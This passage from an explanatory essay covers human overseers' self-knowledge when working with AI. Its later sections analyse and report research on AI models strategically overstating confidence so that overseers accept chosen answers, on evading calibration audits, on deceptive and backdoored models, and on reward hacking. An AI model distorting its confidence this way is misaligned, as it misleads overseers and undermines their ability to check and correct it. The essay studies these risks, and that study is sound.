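The researchers suggest that this smaller difference means people partly noticed the misleading labels. People who had already solved a puzzle may also have seen that a confident wrong answer was no help. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the puzzles themselves. The researchers also didn't compare participants by their self-knowledge, so the results can't show whether someone like Ben would have read the labels better than Ana.

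### What working with an AI does to self-assessment

An overseer's view of her own performance may change when she works with an AI. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once per question, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

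Participants who used AI averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. The researchers report a three-point gain and a four-point overestimate, though both are about 3.5 before rounding.

People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was modest (0.21) and almost the same in a second study. Two other parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, had weaker and mostly non-significant correlations with overestimation. Participants rated their own AI literacy, so people who tend to overrate themselves might have overstated both their knowledge of AI and their test scores. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that learning about AI damages self-assessment.

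The second study, with 452 people, complicates the main result. It offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group without AI. People overestimated their scores by about as much with the AI (3.8 points) as without it (3.9 points), so the AI raised their estimates by about as much as it raised their scores. Their resolution was also nearly the same, with an average type 2 AUC of 0.62 for people with the AI and 0.61 for those without.

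The relationship between skill and self-assessment changed when people used the AI. Without it, the results followed the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model that separates a general upward bias from noise in people's knowledge of their own skill. A noise value above 1 produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern. The value was 1.53 without the AI and 1.13 with it, and the second figure was not clearly different from 1. The lowest scorers with the AI still overestimated themselves more than the highest scorers did, but the gap was smaller than without it.

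This is not necessarily an improvement, because the AI pulled most scores towards its own average of 13.7 and so left smaller differences in skill for people to be unaware of. The researchers acknowledge that the AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware.

Much of the overestimation may come from misjudging the AI. After the first study, participants guessed on average that ChatGPT alone would have got between 17 and 18 questions right, about four more than it did. (A few impossible answers above 20 probably inflated this average.) They guessed that they would have got 11.6 without it, about two more than the earlier sample scored. Most participants (59%) described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer, so for them, estimating their own score mostly meant estimating ChatGPT's.

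Other experiments suggest that AI advice can also make people more confident in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* by Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), people planned events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. In the second of two studies, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not. Those who received it became more confident in their own planning as well as in the AI. Some of this added confidence may have been justified, because people who used the advice wrote more detailed plans. But the researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan, and people who relied on the advice often missed that step.

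The largest shift appears in an experiment with an AI that was nearly always wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong, so that following it could not be a sensible way to answer correctly.

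In the first two of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. With the option of consulting the AI, they declined 6% and 3%. The third experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Mean confidence |
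|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

If the ratings are read as percentages, unpaid people without AI had a net confidence of about +2 points, which is close to perfect, while those with AI had about +66. Both groups came from the same pool and answered the same questions.

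These people may still have known that they couldn't remember the film, and may have reported high confidence because they believed the AI was right. That would again be a failure of system-monitoring. The same confidence would have been about right if the AI had been correct three times out of four. But some people must also have dropped answers they would have got right alone, because those who had the AI gave fewer correct answers in total.

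Payment helped a little. Paid participants consulted the AI slightly less often than unpaid ones, and were right more often when they had access to it. But they still answered too many questions, even without AI. Rewards and penalties were equal, so an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely right than wrong. Paid participants without AI were right on about 42% of the questions they answered, and those with AI on about 17%.

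A fifth experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as many search engines now do. Unpaid participants declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. Removing the button for requesting advice made no obvious difference, so an overseer who sees the AI's opinion without asking for it may be just as affected as one who asks.

Resolution was also low in a study by Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. They showed 295 people 80 faces, each with a verdict, supposedly from either an AI or other people, on whether the face was real or computer-generated. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants' meta-d' was 0.13 with AI guidance and 0.09 with human guidance, while their d' was 0.87 and 0.94. This gives M-ratios of about 0.15 and 0.10, far below Dina's 0.65. The researchers describe the result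 as "some ability" to recognise right and wrong judgments, but confidence ratings this weak would help little in deciding whom to trust.

These values should not be attributed to the AI, because human guidance gave much the same result and no group rated its confidence without guidance. The researchers had also chosen faces of similar difficulty, which tends to lower resolution.

The d' in this study measures how well people told good guidance from bad, though Pearson and colleagues interpret it as how well people told real faces from synthetic ones. The paper defines a hit as a correct verdict when the guidance is correct, and a false alarm as a wrong verdict when the guidance is wrong. Participants followed 76% of the correct guidance and 43% of the incorrect guidance. They were therefore moderately good at choosing which advice to follow, but their confidence barely reflected whether they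 had chosen well.

### What a profile measured without AI leaves out

An overseer's metacognitive profile measured without AI may not hold when she works with AI. Her confidence then refers to an answer that may be partly or wholly the AI's, rather than only her own, so her beliefs about the AI affect her calibration. In the film experiment, a test without AI would have found almost perfect calibration and missed the 66 points of overconfidence in the group with the AI.

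An unaided profile can still be useful. In Caplin and colleagues' experiment, it helped predict who gained more from the AI, but participants knew that the AI was well calibrated. Self-knowledge probably predicts performance better when the overseer already has an accurate picture of the AI, because the overseer then has less to get wrong when monitoring the system.

It is also unclear whether the people who judge themselves most accurately when working alone still do so when working with an AI. They might, even if everyone becomes more confident, but the law-test and film experiments can't settle this because they compared different groups with and without AI. The CT scan experiment that Jussupow describes could help because it tests the same people with and without AI.

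A designer who wanted to measure both abilities could ask overseers for two probabilities on test items with known answers. The overseer would estimate the chance that her own answer is right before seeing the AI's output, and the chance that the AI's answer is right afterwards. Ben would do well on the first estimate and badly on the second. The designer would need to repeat the second test whenever the AI changed, since an overseer who had learned how often one model's "90%" answers were right might be quite wrong about the next model's.

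Asking people how confident they are could itself change how they behave. In the film experiment that measured confidence, unpaid people without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the four experiments that didn't measure it. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing, so they dropped it from the later experiments.

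## When an AI's stated confidence is strategically misleading

An overseer who has learned how often a model's "90%" answers are right still has to assume that "90%" means the same thing for every answer. That assumption fails if the model overstates its confidence only on certain answers, such as those that would advance its own goals if she accepted them.

### Four kinds of miscalibration

Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of being right about a code change but reports 90%. If the gap is random noise, the AI might just as easily report 50% on the next equally difficult change. Noise lowers the signal's resolution but doesn't favour any particular answer.

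The AI could also be uniformly overconfident and report 90% whenever its real chance of being right is 70%. Its numbers would then be like Cleo's, and a fixed mapping would correct them.

Overstated confidence that a model learns from human raters is less consistent. AI companies train models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. If those people prefer assured answers, training makes the model sound more assured. The effect may be larger on some topics than others, perhaps where raters find answers hard to check, so an overseer who learns to correct for it on one kind of task might get the correction wrong on another.

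Finally, the AI might report 90% because the overseer accepts anything above 80% and accepting this change serves one of the AI's goals. For a change unrelated to that goal, it would report 70%.

Only this case-by-case distortion requires anything like intent. The AI must estimate its real chance of being right and predict what the overseer will do, and its stated confidence must depend on both. Philosophers may disagree about whether that amounts to intention, but researchers can test for the dependence by changing what the overseer will accept and checking whether the stated confidence changes.

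A model can learn to inflate its confidence without any such expectation. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward fluency and confidence and penalise restraint, so training produces models that assert things by default. This is still strategic miscalibration, because the inflated confidence serves to win raters' approval rather than to inform, even if the model didn't plan it. The boundary between learned inflation and case-by-case distortion is blurry, since training that often rewarded acceptance might also instil case-by-case distortion without planning.

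### How a calibrated AI can mislead

An AI that distorts its confidence case by case can still pass a calibration test. Suppose two AIs answer the same 100 items equally well. One reports its confidence honestly, while the other has a reason to get 20 of its weaker answers accepted.

| Items | Real chance of being right | Honest AI reports | Selective AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 strong answers | 90% | 90% | 80% |
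| 20 chosen weak answers | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 20 other weak answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The selective AI reports 80% confidence on 80 items. It is right on 54 of the 60 strong answers and 10 of the 20 chosen ones, which is 64 out of 80, or 80%. It is also right on half of the items where it reports 50%, so its calibration error is zero, like the honest AI's. It overstates its confidence by 30 points on the 20 chosen items and understates it by 10 points on the 60 strong ones, and these errors cancel out.

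Ana, who is right 70% of the time on everything, accepts any answer with a stated confidence above 70%. With the honest AI, she accepts 60 answers, keeps 40 of her own and gets 82 items right. With the selective AI, she accepts 80 answers, including all 20 chosen ones, and gets 78 right.

Calibration limits the damage. The answers Ana accepts are right 80% of the time, matching the AI's stated confidence, and she still does better than the 74% she would score by accepting everything. The selective AI can also hide weak answers only if it has enough strong ones to mix them with.

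A test averaged over all items can detect uniform overconfidence, but not errors that cancel out within a confidence level. Murphy's resolution term does differ here, at 0.038 for the honest AI and 0.014 for the selective one. But an auditor who saw only the 0.014 couldn't tell whether the AI was selective, or honest but bad at distinguishing its strong answers from its weak ones.

Auditors can do better by testing for multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many groups of items. If the 20 chosen items all involved payment code, the auditor would find 10 right answers where the AI's confidence implied 16. A calibrated AI would get 10 or fewer right only about once in 400 times. The auditor has to think of the right group, though, and someone who tried hundreds of groupings would probably find a result like this by chance.

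### Why an overseer would believe the number at all

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver can't verify. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analysed how much such messages can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver but has different aims.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, works through a simple version of their model. The sender knows a quantity θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver picks an action a and does best when a = θ, while the sender does best when a = θ + b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between a and its own ideal action, and both know the bias b.

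Let θ be an AI's real chance of being right, a the chance that the overseer acts on, and b 0.1. An AI with a 30% chance of being right then does best if the overseer treats it as 40%. If she took its percentages at face value, it would add 10 points, and if she subtracted 10 points to compensate, it would add 20. Precise percentages can't survive this. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the AI reveals only which of a few intervals θ lies in. At each boundary θₙ, both neighbouring messages must be equally good for the AI, which gives:

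θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

With b = 0.1, there can be at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The AI's stated confidence then conveys only "low" or "high", and the overseer acts on the midpoint of the indicated interval, 15% or 65%. If b is 0.25 or more, only one interval remains and the message carries no information. Wolitzky adds that a sender who always wants the same action may be unable to convey anything.

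The model assumes a single exchange and an overseer who knows the AI's bias and reasons perfectly about it. Such an overseer ends up poorly informed, but she isn't fooled on average. An overseer who didn't suspect a bias would take the percentages at face value and could be systematically misled.

Overseers usually deal with the same AI many times and can check some of its earlier answers. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person deciding whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain. The partner can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract, but the partner may at some point benefit from exploiting its reputation.

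Suppose that an AI that intended to mislead would still report honestly on routine changes, to earn trust for a more important one. Honest reports on routine changes are then no evidence about an AI's motives. An overseer who was initially 90% sure that the AI was trustworthy should still be 90% sure after 50 such reports.

The more recent *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) considers a receiver who trusts any forecaster who passes a calibration test, without reasoning about motives. In one example, each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A vaguer forecaster says only "60%" or "40%", and passes because, in the paper's ten-day sequence, it rains on three of the five "60%" days and two of the five "40%" days. The truthful forecaster also passes, but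 a third, who says "100%" and "0%", fails.

Jain and Perchet prove that a forecaster who merges truthful forecasts in any way and reports their average, as the selective AI did, can pass the calibration test in the long run. The forecaster can gain as much this way as it would by publicly committing in advance to the best possible rule for what to reveal. The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities, that the process behind the outcomes is statistically stable, that the receiver sees every outcome, and that failing the test carries a substantial penalty. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can stay calibrated.

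Real calibration tests also tolerate some error. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a designer who knows the true probabilities and a user who trusts any predictor whose average calibration error stays within a fixed limit. If the designer's payoff depends only on what the user does, the best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report those in the middle accurately. They note that ordinary neural networks often show a similar pattern, which makes the shape of a calibration curve poor evidence of strategic misreporting. They also found a case in which tolerating slightly more error made the user better off.

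A standard that sounds stricter requires forecasts to be right on average across all the cases where the receiver takes the same action. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) shows how a sender with only a limited dataset can choose the forecasts that benefit it most under that standard. The selective AI would meet it too, because 80% of the answers Ana accepts are right, as are 50% of those she rejects.

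### What training does to stated confidence

There is fairly direct evidence that preference training discourages hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes tests in which reward models, the programs that predict raters' preferences during training, scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training therefore seems to discourage admitting doubt rather than encourage sounding especially certain.

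It is less clear whether this inflates the percentages that models state. The same review cites a finding that preference training improved the calibration of stated percentages, even though it damaged the calibration of token probabilities. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work finding that stated percentages still tend to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express uncertainty.

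*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. Their confidence fell less than their accuracy as questions got harder, which also happens in people. The paper suggests preference training as a cause, but imitation of human writing would also explain the pattern.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflation to a small set of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting just ten of them greatly improved calibration. All the models had already been trained as assistants, so the study can't show whether that training created the components. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would be a better test.

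Models that learn to reason are often trained against an answer key, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a justified answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from this reward. With f for the stated confidence and o for the outcome, as before:

reward = o − (f − o)²

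If the AI's real chance of being right is p, an honest report scores p² on average. When p is 0.6, reporting 60% confidence scores an average of 0.36, while reporting 100% scores 0.20. Because p² rises with p, the AI also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every scoring rule has this second property. Under a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, a model that honestly reports its confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average. It would score higher, at 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence.

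Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training reward | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
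|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 37 points and an AUC of 0.50, as one would expect if it reported 100% confidence almost every time. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, a calibration error of 21 points would still be a serious problem for an overseer.

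Later work suggests that the details of calibration training matter. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) documents "selective confidence reward hacking" in a small Qwen model trained with one Brier-type reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models that tend to use only a few confidence values explore too little during this kind of training. Teaching them to use a wider range beforehand improved calibration and resolution across 16 benchmarks.

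A scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the model gains nothing else from its report. Under the Brier penalty, a model that is 70% confident but reports 80% raises its expected penalty by only 0.01, so even a small reward for getting answers accepted could outweigh the increase.

### Stated confidence and internal estimates

To estimate how much information a model has about its own accuracy, researchers often train a probe, a simple program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated confidence of a forecasting model. Answers that the model gave with 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence, but both had an AUC of about 0.76, meaning that stated confidence ranked answers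 about as well as the probe did. Recalibrating the stated confidence should therefore fix most of the problem.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a Qwen model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 66 points on a benchmark of obscure facts. A probe of hidden states was also better than stated confidence at ranking answers, so the stated numbers were missing information. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 30 models on ten tasks and found only weak item-by-item agreement between their expressed confidence and internal signals.

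Models sometimes state higher confidence when they are wrong than when they are right. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models were more confident in their fabrications than in their correct answers, with AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one unusual task and found that the stated confidence of five was either uninformative or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

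These gaps don't show that the models misreported something they knew. Researchers train probes with an answer key, and *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. The paper also cites a finding that the internal pattern that tracks accuracy and the one behind stated confidence are almost unrelated. A model might therefore contain information about its accuracy that it doesn't use when it writes a percentage, much as Dina's confidence didn't reflect all the evidence behind her verdicts.

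### Models with a reason to overstate

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models how likely each of their answers was to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. Some scenarios put pressure on the models to mislead without telling them to, and a separate AI flagged the deceptive responses. In the flagged responses, two models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, rated their ability to defend the answer above its chance of being true, by 3 to 31 points on average. In the unflagged responses, they rated the chance of being true higher.

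How firm an answer sounds matters to readers. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers, people who had not seen the model's ratings said they would be more likely to follow the answer the model had rated easier to defend.

But when asked how likely their deceptive answers were to be true, the models gave average estimates of only 5% to 11%, even after the researchers had told them to give a false answer and report the highest confidence they could justify. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking how likely an answer is to be true than by judging how assured it sounds. This can fail with models trained to answer falsely whenever a hidden trigger appears. Two such models rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be true on average.

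*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) comes closest to testing case-by-case distortion. In its game, a user can do a task herself, reliably but with some effort, or pay an AI to attempt it for a fee that burdens her less than the effort would. The AI earns the fee whether or not it succeeds, and the user sees how well it does only if she delegates. She doesn't know whether the AI is honest or strategic.

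The two-round game provably has no equilibrium in which a strategic AI always reports honestly. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the AI would lose nothing by bluffing.

The model gpt-oss-120b then played the AI's role and was told before each task whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%. It reported 85% on 56% of the tasks where its real chance was 15%, but almost never understated its chances. On real maths questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, its overconfidence rose from about 10 points outside the game to 19 inside it. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

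Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the AI's reports in the first of these experiments would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI. Most of that loss (71%) would remain even if she knew exactly how the AI distorted its reports, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

The prompts told the model that it was strategic, that its reports needn't match its real chances, and that it should maximise its payoff. The user was a formula rather than a person. So the experiment shows that a model can adjust its stated confidence to suit an incentive when assigned that role, but it doesn't show that a model would do so unprompted. In a related setting, *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that AI agents inflated their confidence when it affected what the system allocated to them. Scoring rules designed to reward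 honesty substantially reduced this inflation once the agents had help calculating their payoffs.

There seems to be no documented case of a model strategically misreporting its confidence to a real overseer. This is only weakly reassuring, because the usual calibration tests would miss an AI that misreports selectively, like the one that misled Ana. Developers could look for this behaviour by asking a model the same questions both when something depends on the overseer accepting its answers and when nothing does. The maths experiment made the same comparison, but developers would need to make it without telling the model to be strategic.

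## Are overseers with good self-knowledge easier to mislead?

A model that overstates its confidence gains nothing unless the overseer acts on the number. Overseers with good self-knowledge might be especially likely to act on it, because they notice when they are unsure and look for help. The argument for this worry has four steps:

1. Overseers with good self-knowledge keep their own answer when they are sure and defer when they are not.
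2. Where they are unsure, the AI's stated confidence therefore decides what they accept.
3. A model that sees which of its answers they accept can learn where they are unsure.
4. Overstated confidence aimed at those items will therefore cost them more than it costs other overseers.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument. The first three steps are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because an unsure overseer has less accuracy to lose.

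### What a wrong answer costs Ana and Ben

Ana is still right 70% of the time on all items. Ben is still right 95% of the time on half the items and 45% on the other half, and he knows which half is which. Suppose each adopts the AI's answer whenever its stated confidence is higher than their own. The table shows the average number of correct verdicts each loses per wrong AI answer, calculated from these invented numbers.

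| Confidence stated on the wrong answer | Ana | Ben, errors at random | Ben, all errors where he is unsure | Ben, all errors where he is sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

When the AI states 90%, Ana adopts every wrong answer. She would have been right 70% of the time without it, so she loses 0.70. Ben adopts a wrong answer only where he is unsure. If the errors fall at random, he loses 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.225. If the AI had learned where he is unsure and put all its wrong answers there, he would lose 0.45, which is still less than Ana's 0.70.

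If the AI states 99% confidence and Ben believes it, he loses his protection and defers on every item. He then loses as much as Ana if the errors fall at random. If the AI deliberately gave wrong answers on the items he knows best, he would lose 0.95 for each one. His largest losses therefore come on the items he is surest about, contrary to the argument that the danger lies where he is unsure.

That last figure makes Ben look worse than Ana only because her accuracy is the same on every item. If she got the same items right as Ben without knowing which they were, wrong answers from the AI on the easy half would lower her accuracy on those items by 0.95 too, and the AI would only have to state 71% confidence. So at 99%, self-knowledge stops helping Ben, but it doesn't make him more vulnerable than someone with the same skills and no self-knowledge.

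The argument does hold when the AI states between 45% and 70%. Ana ignores such answers, while Ben accepts them where he is unsure. A model that could state any number could simply state a higher one, but a model that had to pass calibration tests might stay in this range. To get an answer with a 30% chance of being right accepted, it has to overstate its confidence by more than 40 points with Ana, but only by about 16 with Ben on an item where he is unsure. Ben is therefore easier to mislead in this range, but the harm is smaller. His accuracy on those items falls by 15 points, from 45% to 30%, while Ana's would fall by 40.

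Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If a model's goal were to get one particular flawed change accepted, only the decision on that change would matter. If the model could put the flaw in code that Ben finds hard, stating 90% confidence would get the change past him as surely as past Ana.

For most purposes, though, self-knowledge limits the loss until the AI's stated confidence exceeds the overseer's own highest level. Above that level, the loss depends on whether the overseer takes extreme confidence at face value.

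### Do people take extreme confidence at face value?

The "confidence heuristic" is the habit of assuming that a more confident adviser is a better one. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested when people rely on it. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, saw a fictional adviser's estimate and confidence, and could then revise their guess. Confident advisers stated about 95% confidence on average and modest ones about 30%. The researchers set accuracy separately from confidence, so confidence did not indicate who was right.

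The second experiment had 377 participants and varied whether they could find out how accurate their adviser was. The table shows how far they moved towards the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely).

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Modest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available at a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Without feedback, participants moved their estimates almost all the way to the confident adviser's, whether that adviser was right on all five photographs or wrong on all five. With free feedback, the difference in influence between confident and modest advisers was no longer statistically significant, and the advisers' accuracy mattered instead.

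Free feedback also made misplaced confidence harmful to the adviser's reputation. Participants rated advisers who were confident and wrong as the least credible (2.39, against 2.98 for advisers who were modest and wrong). Studies of courtroom testimony found similar effects. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) found that a mistake damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, asked people to choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident, and found that credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence turned out to be justified.

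However, a bad reputation didn't fully protect people from bad advice. Even with free feedback, Sah and colleagues' participants moved about halfway towards the answers of advisers who were always wrong, though some of that movement came on the first photograph, before any feedback. But an overseer who says she distrusts an AI may still be using its answers.

When participants had to pay for feedback, they were less likely to check confident advisers, who most needed checking. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with a modest one. Not buying feedback may have been partly reasonable, because it cost one lottery ticket, a photograph could earn at most two, and it came too late to help with the current guess. Even so, people might also check an AI less if it always sounded certain.

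Feedback on every item doesn't remove the effect either. In the moving-dots experiment by Zonca and colleagues, participants saw the right answer after each trial. One artificial adviser was as accurate as the participant but stated 20 points more confidence on average. Using its advice well meant subtracting the excess, but the estimates imply that participants made only about two-fifths of that correction, so advisers gained influence just by stating more confidence. Similar errors persisted in a second experiment, where the researchers told participants in advance how accurate and how confident each adviser was.

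The same experiments support the claim that people with good self-knowledge follow an adviser's confidence more closely, since those with weaker metacognition gave it too little weight. This helps when the adviser's confidence is informative. None of the advisers aimed its confidence at a participant's weak spots, so the results don't show what happens when it isn't informative. It is mildly reassuring that participants' final accuracy didn't fall when an adviser was 20 points less accurate than the participant but just as confident.

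### Does self-knowledge protect people from bad advice?

The closest thing to a direct test involved children and teenagers. In *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice*, Moses‐Payne, Habicht and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 107 people aged 8 to 17, recruited from London schools. On each trial, participants saw 68 cartoon aliens for three-quarters of a second, judged which of two colours was more common, and rated their confidence. On half of the 80 main trials, a "space advisor" then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that every participant was right about 70% of the time. The advisor was also right 70% of the time.

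This design isolates self-knowledge well. Because there were only two options and the participant and adviser were equally accurate, each should be right in about half of their disagreements. The adviser gave no confidence level and participants got no feedback on these trials, so their only useful guide to whether to switch was their own sense of whether they had been right.

The researchers scored participants by how often they followed the adviser when their own answer was wrong, minus how often they did so when it was right. After controlling for age and sex, participants whose M-ratios were one standard deviation higher scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average. The youngest children, who had the lowest M-ratios, tended to follow conflicting advice equally often whether it was helpful or misleading.

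This is evidence against the argument, but it isn't strong. The analysis was secondary, and the researchers hadn't planned the sample size for it. Each person's score rests on only about eight disagreements of each kind, if the adviser's errors were independent of theirs. The score also combines accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice, so a high score doesn't prove that someone resists bad advice. Most importantly, the adviser made its mistakes at random and never claimed to be certain.

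No published experiment appears to have tested whether metacognitive skill changes the harm from an AI that deliberately overstates its confidence. Such a test would need to hold skill at the task constant, as the alien task did. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong suggestions from a made-up AI didn't mislead the most experienced physicians. But those physicians were also the most accurate diagnosticians, so their resistance may have had nothing to do with self-knowledge.

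### When stubbornness helps

An overseer who sticks to her view because she feels sure may appear to have confirmation bias, the tendency to give too little weight to evidence against one's own view. In *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, Rollwage and Fleming (2021) used simulations to study when this bias does harm. Their simulated agents chose between two options, received a second piece of evidence, and then made a final choice.

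In one version, the strength of the bias depended on the agent's confidence in its first choice. With b for the maximum bias, from 0 to 1, the weight on the second piece of evidence was:

weight on contrary evidence = 1 − 2b(confidence − 0.5)

weight on supporting evidence = 1 + 2b(confidence − 0.5)

An agent that was 50% confident was therefore unbiased, while a fully confident one with b = 1 ignored contrary evidence. Rollwage and Fleming based this on earlier brain-imaging work, in which people processed new evidence fairly evenly after unsure decisions but favoured supporting evidence after confident ones. That pattern also supports the idea that people are most open to outside opinion when they feel unsure. The pattern describes people in general, but good self-knowledge also makes people feel unsure on the items they are likely to get wrong.

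The rule gives some protection against extreme confidence from the AI. Suppose a programmer is 95% sure that some code has a bug, and the AI says it is 99% confident that it doesn't. If she trusts both numbers and treats them as independent, Bayes' rule gives the AI an 84% chance of being right, so she should accept its answer. Under the rule with b = 1, she gives the AI's contrary evidence a tenth of its weight, remains 92% sure of the bug, and keeps her verdict. If she were only 50% sure at the start, she would give the AI's evidence full weight.

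In the simulations, where the second piece of evidence was honest, a bias that stayed at full strength regardless of confidence lowered accuracy from about 85% to 77%. Tying the bias to confidence removed most of that harm. Agents whose bias was tied to confidence did worse than unbiased agents if their M-ratio was below 1, about equally well if it was 1, and better, by roughly two or three percentage points, if it was above 1.

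Holding firm when sure should help more when the evidence is misleading, although Rollwage and Fleming didn't simulate this. The same habit is dangerous for badly calibrated overseers. Cleo, for example, says "90%" on items she gets right only 45% of the time. With b = 1, she would give contrary evidence a fifth of its proper weight on the items where she most needs correcting.

### When the AI changes how sure the overseer feels

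The calculation for Ana and Ben assumes that the AI doesn't impair their self-knowledge. But a persuasive explanation might make Ben doubt a verdict he had been sure of, or feel sure when he should be in doubt.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, a second saw correct AI-generated explanations, and a third saw plausible but wrong explanations. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) gives the main results.

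| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Mean confidence on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the one the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

These figures imply that students who saw misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong answer on about 64% of all questions, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. Confidence rose as much among students who saw misleading explanations as among those who saw correct ones.

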